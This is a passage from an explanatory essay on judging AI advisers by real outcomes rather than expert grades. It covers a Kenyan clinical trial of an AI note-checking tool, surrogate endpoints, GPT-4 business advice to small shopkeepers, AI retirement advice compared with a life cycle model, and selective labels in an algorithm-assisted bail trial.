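After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, which means fewer failures with AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, and a ratio above 1 would mean more failures with AI.

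The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients in the trial saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, and the AI group had more patients there, its raw failure rate would be higher even if the tool helped everywhere. These invented figures show how:

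| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 112 of 5,000 (2.2%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful, an example of Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids this by relying mostly on comparisons within clinics. It also accounts for differences between officers, so that one busy officer with many failures does not dominate the result.

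The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it should be treated with some caution because the direction of the effect changes with the method of analysis. At a failure rate of 2%, the expected number of failures among the 24 control patients in Kawangware is about 0.5, so that clinic's results provide almost no evidence about the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also report that estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

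The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be a worthwhile benefit. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it would mean roughly 2,000 fewer failures, and since the model cost four US cents per patient, each failure avoided would cost about $8 in model fees. The trial gives good reason to doubt a benefit much larger than 13 per 1,000, but it does not establish whether the tool helped or made no difference.

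### Better grades, similar prescriptions

The same panel graded the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits and reached a much clearer verdict. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the note (1.24 to 2.27). These results largely match those of the earlier study, though the graders were different and OpenAI was not involved in this analysis.

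Agweyu and colleagues also checked some specific decisions, but the results show no clear improvement. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76% got antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group. The panel judged the antibiotic decision correct for 42% of these patients in the AI group and 46% in the control group. In the AI group, six of the 30 patients who got malaria drugs had no positive test, compared with seven of 29 in the control group. Officers with the tool diagnosed new high blood pressure slightly less often, in 4.7% of the adults checked, compared with 5.5% in the control group, though this difference could also be due to chance.

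These groups were small. The interval for correct antibiotic use runs from roughly half the odds to one and a half times the odds, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, a saving larger than the cost of running the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and lower spending does not necessarily mean better prescribing. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

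### How many patients it would take

Before the trial, the researchers expected treatment to fail for 2% of patients without the tool and hoped to detect a fall to 1%. They enrolled enough patients for that, but halving the failure rate was a lot to ask of a tool that only comments on notes. Five fewer failures per 1,000 would be a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the sample-size formula for two proportions gives

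n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per group.

That calculation assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. Patients who see the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients who each see a different officer. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients. With the same allowance, the number needed here is about 16,200 per group, or 32,300 in all, more than three times as many as they enrolled. With the patients they had, the chance of detecting a real fall from 2.0% to 1.5% was about one in three.

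Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. The AI group had 14 patients with such events, and the control group had 17. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 54,700 patients per group, before allowing for patients who share an officer. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients in all and decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put the number at about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years.

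Evaluations based on grades need far fewer cases because graded errors are common. An evaluator would need only about 750 graded visits per group to detect the 7.2-percentage-point fall in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found, again before allowing for some visits having the same officer. If grades could replace patient outcomes, a developer could test a new version of the tool in a few weeks.

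### When an early measurement can replace an outcome

Grades used in this way would be a surrogate endpoint for patients' health. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives more familiar examples, such as measuring blood pressure in place of strokes, or a tumour's response to treatment in place of survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but a treatment can improve the surrogate while leaving the outcome no better or making it worse.

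The best-known case of the latter is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. Doctors had drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats and hoped that this would prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes the main comparison, in which 1,498 patients received flecainide, encainide or a placebo. The investigators stopped it early because patients on the drugs were dying at a higher rate than those on the placebo. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, so if the investigators had counted only heartbeats, they would have declared both drugs a success.

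In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to avoid this. His definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, requires that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice researchers check four conditions, listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis:

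- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment no longer has a significant effect on the true outcome.

The last condition is the most demanding. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, the idea behind it is that

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

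The condition is that once the surrogate is known, also knowing who got the treatment does not improve the prediction of the outcome. For AI Consult, this would mean that patients whose visits got the same grade did equally well whether or not the officer had the tool. The heart drugs failed this condition because they caused deaths in a way that the count of extra beats did not measure.

The Penda trial cannot validate grades by this method because it did not establish that the tool improves patients' results. Finding no significant effect after adjusting for grades would not help, since a trial too small to detect an effect before the adjustment will probably not detect one afterwards.

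### Combining two sets of data

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to estimate a treatment's effect on an outcome that the experiment never measured. The experiment shows how the treatment changes several early measurements, and separate records show how those measurements relate to the later outcome. The surrogate index is a person's later outcome as predicted from their early measurements, using the separate records. The estimated effect is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

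Suppose, purely for illustration, that records from other clinics showed that a diagnostic error raises the risk of treatment failure by 1.5 percentage points and a treatment error by 1.0 point. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult reduced these errors by 5.5 and 7.2 points. The predicted reduction in failures would be

0.055 × 1.5 + 0.072 × 1.0 ≈ 0.15 percentage points,

or 1.5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That is well within the trial's interval, but detecting it directly would take roughly 130,000 patients per group. With these invented risks, a clear improvement in grades and an inconclusive trial are exactly what one would expect.

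The method depends on three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random once the analysis accounts for known differences between people. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the early measurements. The link between those measurements and the outcome must be the same in the records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, using what had happened at three other sites. The prediction came close to the measured effect over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the measured effect. They propose that researchers build a library of surrogates that have passed such tests.

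The California study could use early employment to predict later employment, but a grade for a clinical note measures something different from a patient's recovery. Online companies have the same advantage as the California study because they usually compare early and late versions of the same measure, such as how many people use a service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The companies' experts also said that learning good surrogates from experiments takes a large collection of past long-run experiments, which few companies have, and concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Medical AI has nothing like Netflix's collection of experiments.

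Ordinary clinic records can also mislead, because severe illness is both harder to diagnose and more likely to end badly. The records would show diagnostic errors followed by bad outcomes even if the errors did no harm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such a hidden common cause makes a surrogate index overestimate a treatment's long-term effect. The hidden cause can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse.

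At Penda, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they felt they needed, even if they didn't need them. An index that treated visits to other clinics as a bad outcome would therefore have scored officers higher for prescribing unnecessary drugs.

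### Do better grades mean healthier patients?

Few studies have compared grades with anything closer to the truth. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, from two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had never met them also graded both versions from the written notes.

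The academic physicians found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the AI's comments. For the same 59 patients, the on-site doctors who had examined them found a fall of only 4 points, with a standard error of 5. Among the 450 patients in the main analysis, the on-site doctors found a fall of 1 point, from 64%. Laboratory tests also gave little support to the academics' view. After reading the AI's comments, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they missed about as many real cases as before. The health workers said the AI had helped them give better care in 95% of visits.

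The academics may still have been right. The sample is small, and the researchers picked the 59 patients because the on-site doctors had seen serious problems in the patients' first plans or large changes between versions. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment the AI suggested. They may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site doctors may have known that these patients were unlikely to keep taking their pills. The on-site doctors' grades are also only opinions. Still, the result suggests that people who only read the notes may see improvements that people who met the patient do not.

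The Kenyan figures suggest a further gap between grades and results. Graders found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for only 2.0% of the control patients in the trial. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different periods and slightly different sets of clinics. On these figures, even if every failure had followed a treatment error, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure. Many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may then change outcomes only slightly.

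But two weeks is too short to observe some of the harm that errors cause. Untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke ten years later, and unnecessary antibiotics make infections harder to treat in other people. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a whooshing sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, which may need surgery. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home, and a phone call two weeks later might well have recorded that he had recovered from his cold. In cases like his, a careful physician's grade could predict the patient's future health better than the trial's two-week outcome.

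Graded quality therefore does not yet qualify as a surrogate endpoint for patients' health. The grades are good evidence that AI Consult brought officers' notes closer to what experienced physicians recommend, which most people would want from a medical adviser, but they cannot show how many patients are healthier as a result. To learn that, researchers would need several trials that record both grades and patients' outcomes, ideally in clinics with sicker patients, where failures are common enough to measure.

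### A result about last year's model

The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the results appeared eleven months later. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which was already no longer OpenAI's strongest model for health questions when Korom and colleagues wrote up the earlier study. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, and they call their result a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A trial of 139,000 patients at the same pace would have run into 2028, when hardly anyone would still have been using the model it tested.

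A stronger model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but some limits on the tool's benefit have little to do with the model. Officers often don't follow the advice, and many of the patients it concerns would recover anyway. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and not at all in 23%.

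Penda designed AI Consult so that its model can be replaced, and new models come out much faster than anyone can run a trial of patient outcomes. A validated surrogate would be most useful when the model changes, but the assumptions behind it are also weakest then. Even if researchers showed that better grades meant healthier patients when officers used GPT-4o, the link might not hold for a later model, especially one trained to write what graders like.

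## AI advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs and to household savers

Shopkeepers know within weeks whether they are making more money, so researchers can judge business advice by revenue and profit instead of expert grades. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) judged advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 this way, in a randomized trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. The businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms and computer shops. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Profits before the trial averaged about 19,600 shillings a month, or roughly $120.

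The researchers randomly assigned 322 of the owners to receive access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser was GPT-4, instructed to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 owners received links to business training guides, which served as a placebo because earlier studies had found that such guides have almost no effect. Only one owner later mentioned using them.

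The control group could still use AI, and 38% of its members said before the trial that they used ChatGPT at least once a week. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding this adviser to whatever the owners already used. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports much lower use, saying that 80% of owners had never used a generative AI tool.

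All the owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four in roughly the first two months after it began. The researchers capped extreme values and combined the four revenue and profit figures into one index, measured in standard deviations. The table shows the effects from the 2024 working paper, with owners split at the median of their earlier performance.

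| Owners | Effect on the index | 95% interval | Equivalent change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | About 8% lower |

The average effect is small because a loss in one half partly offsets a gain in the other: (0.19 − 0.09) / 2 = 0.05. In the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*), the gain is over 15% and the loss is nearly 10%.

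The weaker owners' loss is better established than the stronger owners' gain. If the percentages scale with the index, the weaker owners lost between 3% and 13%, while the stronger owners' result could be anything from a 2% loss to a 30% gain. A few very successful businesses make the stronger half's average noisy. The researchers accordingly write in the published abstract that strong performers "may have benefited", but in their magazine article they state without qualification that AI raised these owners' revenue and profit by 15%.

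### How far to trust the split

Differences between subgroups are harder to detect than average effects. If the average effect in a trial has a standard error of s, the effect in each half of the sample has a standard error of about √2 × s, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of

√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s.

A trial therefore needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two halves of its sample as to detect an average effect of the same size. In the working paper, the difference was 0.27 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.013. If the adviser affected both halves equally, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. That p-value implies a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.48. The paper prints the interval as −0.06 to 0.48, which includes zero, but the minus sign is probably a misprint.

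Subgroup differences are also easy to find by accident. If a researcher splits a sample in k unrelated ways and none of them really matters, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 14% for three splits and 64% for twenty. Otis and colleagues limited this risk by registering three splits, by earlier performance, gender and ChatGPT use, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey. Only earlier performance made a clear difference, and it was still significant after they corrected for having tested all three.

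Temporary good luck among the "strong" owners cannot explain why the adviser seemed to help one half of the owners and hurt the other. Some strong owners may only have had a lucky few months and been bound to fall back, but the same would be true of those in the control group.

The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the estimate shrank from 0.27 in the working paper to a little over 0.20 in the published version. The direction was also surprising, because AI had helped the weakest workers most in earlier experiments on tasks such as writing and customer support. That calls for some extra caution, although running a shop is a much broader task than writing a press release.

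### Similar advice, different choices

The chat logs provide no evidence that the stronger owners asked better questions. Among owners who used the adviser, the median number of messages was nine in the weaker half and eight in the stronger half, and the median number of suggestions was 15 in both. The researchers also trained a model to predict which half an owner belonged to from the owner's questions. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always naming the larger group, and it did no better when given the AI's answers.

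The owners did differ in what they changed afterwards. In the weaker half, about 53% of those with the adviser described advertising or cutting prices, compared with 41% of those without it. In the stronger half, owners with the adviser were more likely to credit it for changes and used about 20% more uncommon words to describe them, which suggests the changes were more specific to their businesses. One cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

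Two conversations that the researchers published in full show how owners could respond differently to plausible advice. A fast-food seller from the stronger half objected that unusual dishes would raise prices and drive away customers on low incomes. A milk seller from the weaker half followed a suggestion to stock other dairy products, found that customers did not like them, and came back to ask what else to sell. Two conversations are weak evidence, and the milk seller may just have been unlucky.

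Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners had the judgment to pick suggestions that suited their businesses, while the weaker ones picked generic suggestions that cost money and brought in too few customers. This is plausible, but the trial did not randomize who used tactics such as discounts and advertising, so it cannot show that they caused the losses. These tactics are also not bad for every business, since 55% of the stronger owners without the adviser mentioned them, slightly more than the share of weaker owners with the adviser.

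The researchers' explanation has also changed. An early account of the trial, *Does ChatGPT Really Help Small Businesses?*, quotes them as saying that the effect depended on the tasks owners wanted help with, and reports that the owners who did badly had asked about harder ones. The later analysis found no such difference in the questions. The researchers had registered seven possible mechanisms in advance, including better management practices, and found no clear effect on any of them after correcting for multiple tests. They developed the explanation based on judgment afterwards, while exploring the data, and would need another trial to test it.

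### A track record depends on the users

Whatever the mechanism, the split affects how anyone should read an AI adviser's track record. Suppose a share s of its users resemble the stronger half of the Kenyan owners and the rest resemble the weaker half. On the working paper's estimates, its average effect is

0.19s − 0.09(1 − s).

The average effect is a gain of 0.13 standard deviations if 80% of the users are strong, but a loss of 0.03 if only 20% are. Since the adviser is the same in both cases, a track record describes how an adviser performs with a particular kind of user. A record built up among successful entrepreneurs could mislead a struggling one.

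Expert graders who had read only GPT-4's suggestions could easily have missed this, because they would probably have given similar marks to the advice that each half received. The physicians who graded visits at Penda Health were better placed because they saw what the clinical officers did after getting the AI's comments.

The trial is too limited to show that struggling business owners should avoid AI advice. It tested a model from early 2023, relied on the owners' own figures and followed them for about two months, which may be too short for advertising spending to pay off. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a newer randomized trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala, which could show whether the pattern recurs with another tool.

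### Comparing advice with a theory of saving

Two months may be enough to judge a price cut, but advice on saving for retirement can take forty years to prove itself. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, avoid the wait by using a different proxy, agreement with an economic theory of good decisions. In the standard life cycle model, a person chooses how much to spend each year so as to maximize the expected value of

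u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …, where u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

Here c₀ is this year's spending, c₁ is next year's, and so on. The discount factor β is the weight the person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as spending rises, and therefore how much the person dislikes risk. Because an extra dollar is worth more when spending is low, the best plan in the model is to save in good years and draw on the savings after a job loss or in retirement.

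To find out what AI would recommend, the researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22. In one example, a simulated 26-year-old has an after-tax income of $62,223 and savings of $24,380. The researchers take a prompt from a survey respondent in similar circumstances, replace the figures with the simulated person's, and send it to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model. The resulting advice includes an emergency fund, automatic investments and a separate account for fun. A second model converts this advice into specific amounts, with $44,378 to spend, $5,400 to put into safe assets and $12,445 to put into diversified share funds. The simulation then draws a pay change and investment returns at random, and the process repeats each year until the person dies or turns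 90.

The researchers can also calculate what the life cycle model recommends for the same simulated people with the same luck. This removes the noise and provides the missing counterfactual, but only within the simulated economy.

### What the comparison found

GPT-5.2 did well on the broad principles. In every age group, more than 20% of the survey respondents had less than $10,000 in savings, whereas almost all the simulated people who followed the AI's advice had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, but nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds. On average they held about 65% of their savings in shares, and that proportion fell after age 45, as the theory recommends.

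These comparisons favor the AI because the simulated people follow its advice every year from the start of their working lives. When the researchers applied a single year's advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Much of the difference therefore comes from sticking to a saving plan for decades. The simulated people also have no debts, while "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the real prompts.

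The advice was worse at handling shocks. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice led them to cut their spending by about the same proportion, even if they had plenty of savings. In the life cycle model, spending barely fell. The cost of such a cut can be large. With γ = 5.3, the value that best fits the AI's own recommendations, an extra dollar is worth

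2^5.3 ≈ 39

times as much to a person after spending has halved as it was before.

GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means restoring the planned mix of investments after prices move. Suppose a saver has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20%. Shares now make up $72,000 of the $112,000 total, or about 64%. If the target is still 60%, then under the benchmark model the saver would move some money back into bonds. GPT-5.2 tended to advise only on where to put new savings, so the saver would keep taking more risk than planned.

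The researchers also wrote a prompt with full financial details, assumptions about the economy and an instruction to act as a professional adviser. This prompt made spending steadier after a job loss but did not fix the rebalancing problem. So the quality of the advice depends partly on what the user writes. Every simulated person in the household study follows the advice exactly, whereas the two groups in the Kenyan trial asked similar questions but acted on the answers differently.

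GPT-5.2 also recommended putting about half a percentage point less of a person's savings into diversified shares that year when the researchers added "I am a woman" to the prompt instead of "I am a man". Differences in what men and women had written lowered the figure for women by about another percentage point.

### When the theory may be wrong

Disagreement between the AI and the model does not show which of them is mistaken. GPT-5.2 recommended so much saving that the researchers could reproduce its advice only by setting β to 1.034, which means caring more about next year than about this one. Leaving aside the risk of dying first, well-being thirty years from now would count

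1.034³⁰ ≈ 2.7

times as much as well-being today. Few people would endorse that. But the model does not include any wish to leave money to children, which would justify saving more. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that the advice may aim high because people usually save less than an adviser tells them to. If so, it could be too cautious for the obedient people in the simulation and about right for real ones.

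The choice of goal also affects which users seem to get better advice. Prompts from people who had never asked AI about money led to 5.7% less wealth at 60, mainly because the AI told them to save less. But the goal in the model is well-being from spending over a lifetime, not wealth at 60, so if GPT-5.2 recommends too much saving in general, they may have received the better advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) presents such gaps as differences in advice quality.

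Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that there are no clear benchmarks for AI financial advice and no accepted framework for how it should vary between groups of people. The researchers therefore put most weight on principles that hold across many versions of the life cycle model, such as diversification and keeping a savings buffer. Agreement with these principles is still weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.2's training data presumably included many textbooks and articles that recommend the same things. The result shows that the AI can apply standard financial advice to untidy questions from ordinary people, but not that the standard advice is right.

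This proxy is more practical than a trial because researchers can repeat the comparison whenever a new AI model appears. Choukhmane and colleagues did so with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found similar strengths and weaknesses. However, each test used a single exchange, and they acknowledge that real users may have longer conversations in which the AI could ask about their goals. A woman who wants to leave her savings to her grandchildren should spend them more slowly than the optimum in the comparison model. An AI that learned of her goal and advised her accordingly would score worse.

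## AI bail recommendations and the outcomes a judge's decision hides

If a judge sets bail conditions that keep a defendant in jail until trial, no one learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The court's data therefore have selective labels, meaning that they record this outcome only for defendants who were released. This problem doesn't arise in a simulated economy, where researchers can calculate how a saver would have fared under a different plan.

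The missing outcomes can make a harsh adviser look accurate. In an invented example, 2,000 similar defendants come before a court, and the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In each half, 300 people would commit a crime if released and 700 would not.

| Decision and behaviour | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm | Known to the court? |
|---|---|---|---|
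| Released, no crime | 650 | 360 | Yes |
| Released, crime | 150 | 40 | Yes |
| Jailed, would not have committed a crime | 50 | 340 | No |
| Jailed, would have committed a crime | 150 | 260 | No |

If a correct decision means releasing people who would commit no crime and jailing those who would, judges were right in 80% of cases without the algorithm and only 62% with it. With the algorithm, they jailed 290 more people needlessly. The court cannot learn this from its records. If it checks only the people it released, the algorithm will seem to have helped, because 90% of them (360 of 400) committed no crime with it, compared with 81% (650 of 800) without it.

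A careers adviser could build a misleading record in the same way. If she told nearly everyone to turn down risky jobs, the few people she encouraged would mostly do well, and nobody would see the good jobs the others turned down.

### The trial in Dane County

From 2017 to 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a randomized trial of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a fixed formula, much simpler than a chatbot, that uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags some people as likely to commit a violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out of jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

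According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the score. Judges could ignore the score, and they always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest too. A county memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), announced that judges would get the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

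*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The table uses counts from the study's 2024 preprint.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
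| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Judges agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 76% when they saw it. They set cash bail about equally often, in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it, so the score influenced who got cash bail more than how many people did.

### Comparing mistakes that nobody can count

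Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two types of mistake. A false negative is the release of someone who then commits a crime, which the court can observe. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime if released without it. Some defendants pay their bail and go home, but their behavior afterward does not show what they would have done with no money at stake.

Randomization makes it possible to find the difference in false positives between the two groups, even though the number in each group is unknown. Everyone who would commit no crime if released either gets released or becomes a false positive:

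safe releases + false positives = people who would commit no crime if released.

Because chance formed the groups, the total on the right is the same in both, apart from luck. Any fall in safe releases must therefore come with an equal rise in false positives. In the invented example, safe releases fell from 650 to 360, so false positives rose by 290. False negatives fell from 150 to 40. The net change is

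290 − 110 = 180 more mistakes per 1,000 cases,

which is the 18-point fall in accuracy. (The 2025 article prints one equation in this argument with a sign reversed, but its final formula is correct.) The evaluator still does not know whether accuracy fell from 80% to 62% or, say, from 70% to 52%.

The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is reasonable if they do not know whether the judge saw it. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not change how the judge decides others, which is less certain because the same judges decided cases with and without the score. If they learned from it which defendants were risky, their decisions without it would also improve, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. Researchers at Penda Health avoided this problem by randomizing clinicians instead of patients. Judges may also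 differ in how they respond to a score. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) simulated alternative judges for the Dane County cases to see how biases in these responses change the estimated effect on decisions.

Showing judges the score made no statistically significant difference to how often they were mistaken about new crimes (recorded in 25% of cases), missed court dates (18%) or violent crimes (5%). Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which showing the score would be most useful, and found that judges should see it only when a defendant had the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Even then, the share of mistaken decisions would fall by only about one percentage point.

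The trial could easily have missed a real improvement, although the researchers call their estimates relatively precise. Agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points. If no other decisions changed, and all of these went from wrong to right, mistakes would have fallen by 5.6 points. A rough calculation from the counts, assuming that a quarter of the people released were arrested again, gives a standard error of about 3.6 points for the change in mistakes. The trial would then have had only about a one in three chance of detecting even this best-case improvement, or a little higher after adjusting for differences between defendants.

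The researchers present their findings as an illustration of the method because they used interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report on the trial for the county.

### Judges against the algorithm

The trial had no group in which the PSA's recommendations were automatically followed, but researchers can calculate its recommendation for every case and ask what would have happened if the court had followed it. Judges did not see the score in 943 cases. The answer for these cases depends only on the 284 in which the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation, because following the PSA would not have changed the decision in the rest.

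In 195 of those cases the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of these people committed a crime. Following the PSA would have avoided 60 false negatives and added 135 false positives. In the other 89 cases the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended release. Nobody knows how many of these people would have committed a crime if released, so we can only bound the result by assuming first that none of them would have, then that all of them would.

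| Change if the PSA replaced the judge | None of the 89 would have committed a crime | All 89 would have |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | +46 | +135 |
| False negatives | −60 | +29 |
| All mistakes | −14 | +164 |

In this example, the PSA would certainly produce more false positives, but it might make slightly fewer mistakes overall or many more. A larger trial of the same kind would not resolve this, because the uncertainty comes from missing outcomes, not chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range somewhat by combining both groups, since judges who saw the score released more of the people for whom it recommended release.

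In the study, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges, with no clear difference in false negatives. Whether the judges or the PSA did better therefore depends on how bad each type of mistake is. For new crimes, the evidence favours the judges only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. If the two are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive. The article's abstract states, without this qualification, that replacing judges with the score makes decisions less accurate.

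The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates but only 0.35 for violent crimes, partly because violent crimes are so rare. Only about 5% of defendants commit one, so nearly every cash bail counts as a mistake, and the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases. A judge's decision to set bail because a defendant had missed earlier court dates would also count as a mistake under this measure.

The same method can test an algorithm that no judge ever saw. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs for each defendant to Llama 3, an open-weight language model released in 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It had to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", and cash bail if the risk of crime or missed court dates was too high. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judges and produced substantially more false positives, overall and in every group by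 race and gender. There was generally no clear difference in false negatives.

This is weak evidence about what language models can do. Much stronger models now exist, and the judges had the police officer's account, which Llama 3 did not get. The prompt also didn't specify how many needless bails were acceptable to prevent one crime, so a different instruction might have made the model more lenient.

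### Whether bail would have prevented the crime

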